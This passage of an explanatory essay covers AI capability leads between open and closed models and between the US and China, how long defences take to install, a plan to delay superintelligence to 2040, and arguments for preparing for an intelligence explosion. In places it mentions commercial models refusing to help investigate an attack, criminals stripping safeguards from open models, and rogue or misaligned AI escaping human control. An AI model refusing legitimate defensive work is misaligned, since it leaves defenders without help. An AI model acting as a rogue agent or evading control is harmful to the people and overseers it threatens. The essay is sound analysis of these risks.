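| Chinese and American models, general ability, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

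These gaps may be underestimates. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones that developers can't prepare for, and finds that public tests understate the lag of open models by almost a factor of two, so a four-month lag could be nearly eight. Private tests have problems too, because some services that run open models for testers may run them badly. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, also judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

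Months are also an awkward unit for measuring a lead, because the frontier moves in jumps and several companies take turns moving it. The four-month gap in Epoch AI's index corresponds to 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The top American companies probably meet Kokotajlo's three-month condition for now. But he also wants at least one of them to have an aligned AI, and none of these tests measures that. If the second-best AI is two months behind the leading one, but the best AI that defenders have good reason to trust is a year behind it, defenders would have to absorb a one-year lead.

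A small capability gap between open and closed models can help defenders or attackers. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack when commercial models refused. But criminals can download the same model and remove its safeguards. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the narrower gap gives defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

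### Why the gaps may not last

Companies now catch up partly by learning from the leader's published research and from its models' answers to customers. A company whose AI did most of its research might keep its best model to itself. Rivals would then have less to learn from, and outsiders might not know how far ahead the company was, because Epoch AI and AISI can't test a model they don't know about.

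Automated research would not by itself make a lead longer in months. A follower that started six months behind, with the same resources and on the same path, would reach each stage six months after the leader, however fast both were moving. But the difference in ability at any moment would grow, and the leader could use it to hinder the follower.

A lead would also lengthen if the leader had more chips. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that his team guesses that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times as fast. If two companies started level but one had ten times as many chips, it would achieve in six months what would take the other company 18 months, putting it 12 months ahead.

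The gap could shrink instead if the leader had to wait for slow experiments, or if it paused for safety while its rivals carried on. The record since 2024 is good evidence that leads have been short while people did most of the research, but much weaker evidence of how long leads would be once AI did most of it.

### How long defences take to install

Even software defences can arrive too late. Mozilla publishes the code for security fixes to its Firefox browser before it sends the update to users, so attackers can see where a flaw is while users are still exposed to it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models at cybersecurity, so an attacker did not need a lead.

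Defenders can gain time if they get a new model first. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners before the public, and they used it to find and fix security flaws. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counts about 1,500 serious flaws disclosed by 21 notable organisations in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the model's release. This count overstates how much safer computers had become, because fixes protect only the computers on which they are installed.

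Physical defences are slower, and the programmes already under way vary a great deal:

| Programme | What it has built or plans | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's microphones for detecting drones | About 9,500 sensors by July 2024 | About two years from the first Shahed attacks | Less than €50 million |
| American sewage monitoring | About 1,500 sites covering 45% of people | 2020 to 2025 | Roughly $2 billion, including airport tests and research |
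| Faster results from SecureBio's sequencing network | Three days instead of fourteen | One year planned | $17.2 million |
| European Union defences against drones and similar threats | About a third of programmes likely to be ready | By 2030 | Six times as much in 2025 as in 2024 |

Ukraine built its network quickly because it was under attack and the sensors were cheap. The American sewage-monitoring network grew during a pandemic. Neither is a good guide to how fast a government at peace would pay for protection against something that has never happened.

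Air treatment would be a much bigger job, because it has to reach the places where people infect each other. The United States has about 130 million households. If each needed two portable filters at $150 each, the 260 million filters would cost $39 billion, about 20 times what the country spent on sewage monitoring from 2020 to 2025. If factories could supply 50 million filters a year, the work would take about five years and two months.

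If the defenders' AI is six months behind and nobody orders the filters until that AI recommends them, the last home gets its filters after 68 months. Halving the AI's lag would save three months, while doubling the factories' output would save 31, so production matters far more than the lead for a defence this slow. Ordering the filters before anyone had a dangerous AI would help most, and this is possible because people already know how to make them.

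Advanced AI might do this kind of work much faster, as Buterin expects, but a rogue could use the same robots.

### Delaying superintelligence until 2040

Governments could also gain time by slowing AI down. Kokotajlo argues in Axios' *First look* that delaying superintelligence "gives society more time to prepare". *AI 2040*, his organisation's plan for the United States and China, would delay it by ten years, to 2040, assuming it would otherwise arrive in 2030.

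A country acting alone could not gain nearly as much time without giving up its lead. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that American companies are about six months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could slow down by only a few months if it wanted to stay ahead. That might be enough time to repair important software, but not to put filters in 130 million homes. The United States could try to slow China too, through export controls, sabotage or even military strikes, but that would risk a war.

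Under the plan, the two countries would instead trace existing AI chips and move them to datacentres that inspectors from both could visit. Astral Codex Ten says the planners expect to find 98.5% of the chips, and that the equipment for checking what the chips are being used for would take one or two years to develop. Both countries would then raise the permitted level of AI ability together. Companies would have to publish their research and how they train their models, partly so that outsiders could spot dangerous work and partly so that more companies could catch up. If that worked, it would shorten the leads that worry Kokotajlo and give defenders more time.

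Astral Codex Ten gives three reasons not to wait much longer than a decade or two. Agreements between rivals tend to break down, as the New START nuclear treaty did before it expired in 2026. After somewhat more than ten years, a country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might be able to start an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. And training keeps getting cheaper, so a university department's computers might eventually be enough to train a dangerous AI. Even so, ten years would be long enough for every programme in the table above.

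Davidson has objected that countries would keep building datacentres during the slowdown, piling up what the Lawfare interviewer Kevin Frazier called "dry tinder". If they ended up with 100 times as much computing power and the deal then collapsed, research would go about ten times as fast by Kokotajlo's estimate, and a transition that would have taken a year could take five weeks. Filters and sensors already installed would still work, but defenders would have almost no time to add anything new.

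Kokotajlo proposes fitting the new datacentres with switches that let either government destroy them. In case somebody sabotaged the switches, he also suggests building America's datacentres in Mongolia and China's in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them. Each owner would then have good reason to destroy its own chips before they were seized. He admits that destroying the datacentres would crash the economy, but regards it as a last resort that is better than a world war.

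Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement raised other objections. One thought researchers would probably discover a way to make superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that publishing all research would help them. This reader would restrict advanced AI research to people with security clearances. Kokotajlo replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to a stricter version if governments wanted one. Another reader would limit the supply of chips instead of trying to slow new ideas, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years.

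The plan's politics may be its weakest part. One reader doubted that presidential candidates would ever see AI safety and relations with China as a single problem, and thought a government frightened of AI companies might simply take them over. The researcher Richard Ngo argues that the plan reinforces the idea that the United States is in a race with China that it could win, when both would likely lose control. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo might be right, and that the plan should have called for the United States to regulate its own companies before making a deal. Frazier said Kokotajlo's latest estimate of the plan's chances was 18%, up from 15% before the Hugging Face attack.

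### Preparing before an intelligence explosion

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, researchers at Forethought, argue that preparations should start now. They estimate that AI could do a century of technological development in less than ten years.

Their reasoning starts with the growth of AI labour. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold, so the number of AI workers could grow 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If AI and human researchers contributed equally in one year and both trends continued, their combined effort would be about 13 times as large a year later.

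People and governments would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the past century's inventions while awake only one hour and 40 minutes a day. At ten times the historical speed, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier choice.

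Defenders who took five years to install a defence would have to cope with 50 years' worth of new technology before they finished. Drone defences already risk going out of date before anyone can use them, and almost any specialised defence could have the same problem. Clean air, secure buildings and spare laboratory capacity should stay useful for longer, because they don't depend on guessing exactly what an attacker will invent.

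MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some dangers will come before aligned superintelligence can help, and that some solutions have to be in place before then, though they accept that it could solve many problems later. They suggest spreading datacentres and chip production across democratic countries, keeping advanced AI available to many organisations, and building AI tools that help officials make decisions. They would also remove rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use AI. That could save defenders months, since a trusted AI is little use in an emergency if a health agency needs a year to approve buying it.

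If AI research labour grows 25-fold a year, four researchers could do next year what takes 100 today. That is a good reason to postpone work that consists mostly of thinking, such as designing a vaccine against a germ nobody has seen, but not to postpone making filters, training inspectors or passing laws. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slower progress wherever it depends on expensive or lengthy experiments, as in drug development. A rogue AI might therefore invent new cyberattacks faster than defenders could test new medicines.

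The forecast could also be wrong. It assumes that trends in computing power and efficiency continue until AI can replace human researchers, and that more research effort keeps producing more technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect training runs to reach limits on electricity and other resources after growing about another 10,000-fold. If progress stalled before then, governments might have spent heavily on a threat that was still decades away.

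Kokotajlo agrees that longer timelines leave more room to develop and install defences. But he thinks the best strategy is to make sure the most powerful AIs at any given time are aligned. Misaligned AIs might be tolerable if they were weaker than the aligned ones.

The cost of preparing too early depends on the defence. Stockpiled respirators expire and drone sensors go out of date. But at the Houston programme's prices, monitoring sewage at 1,000 sites would cost $520 million over ten years, and it would detect ordinary outbreaks even if no rogue AI ever appeared.
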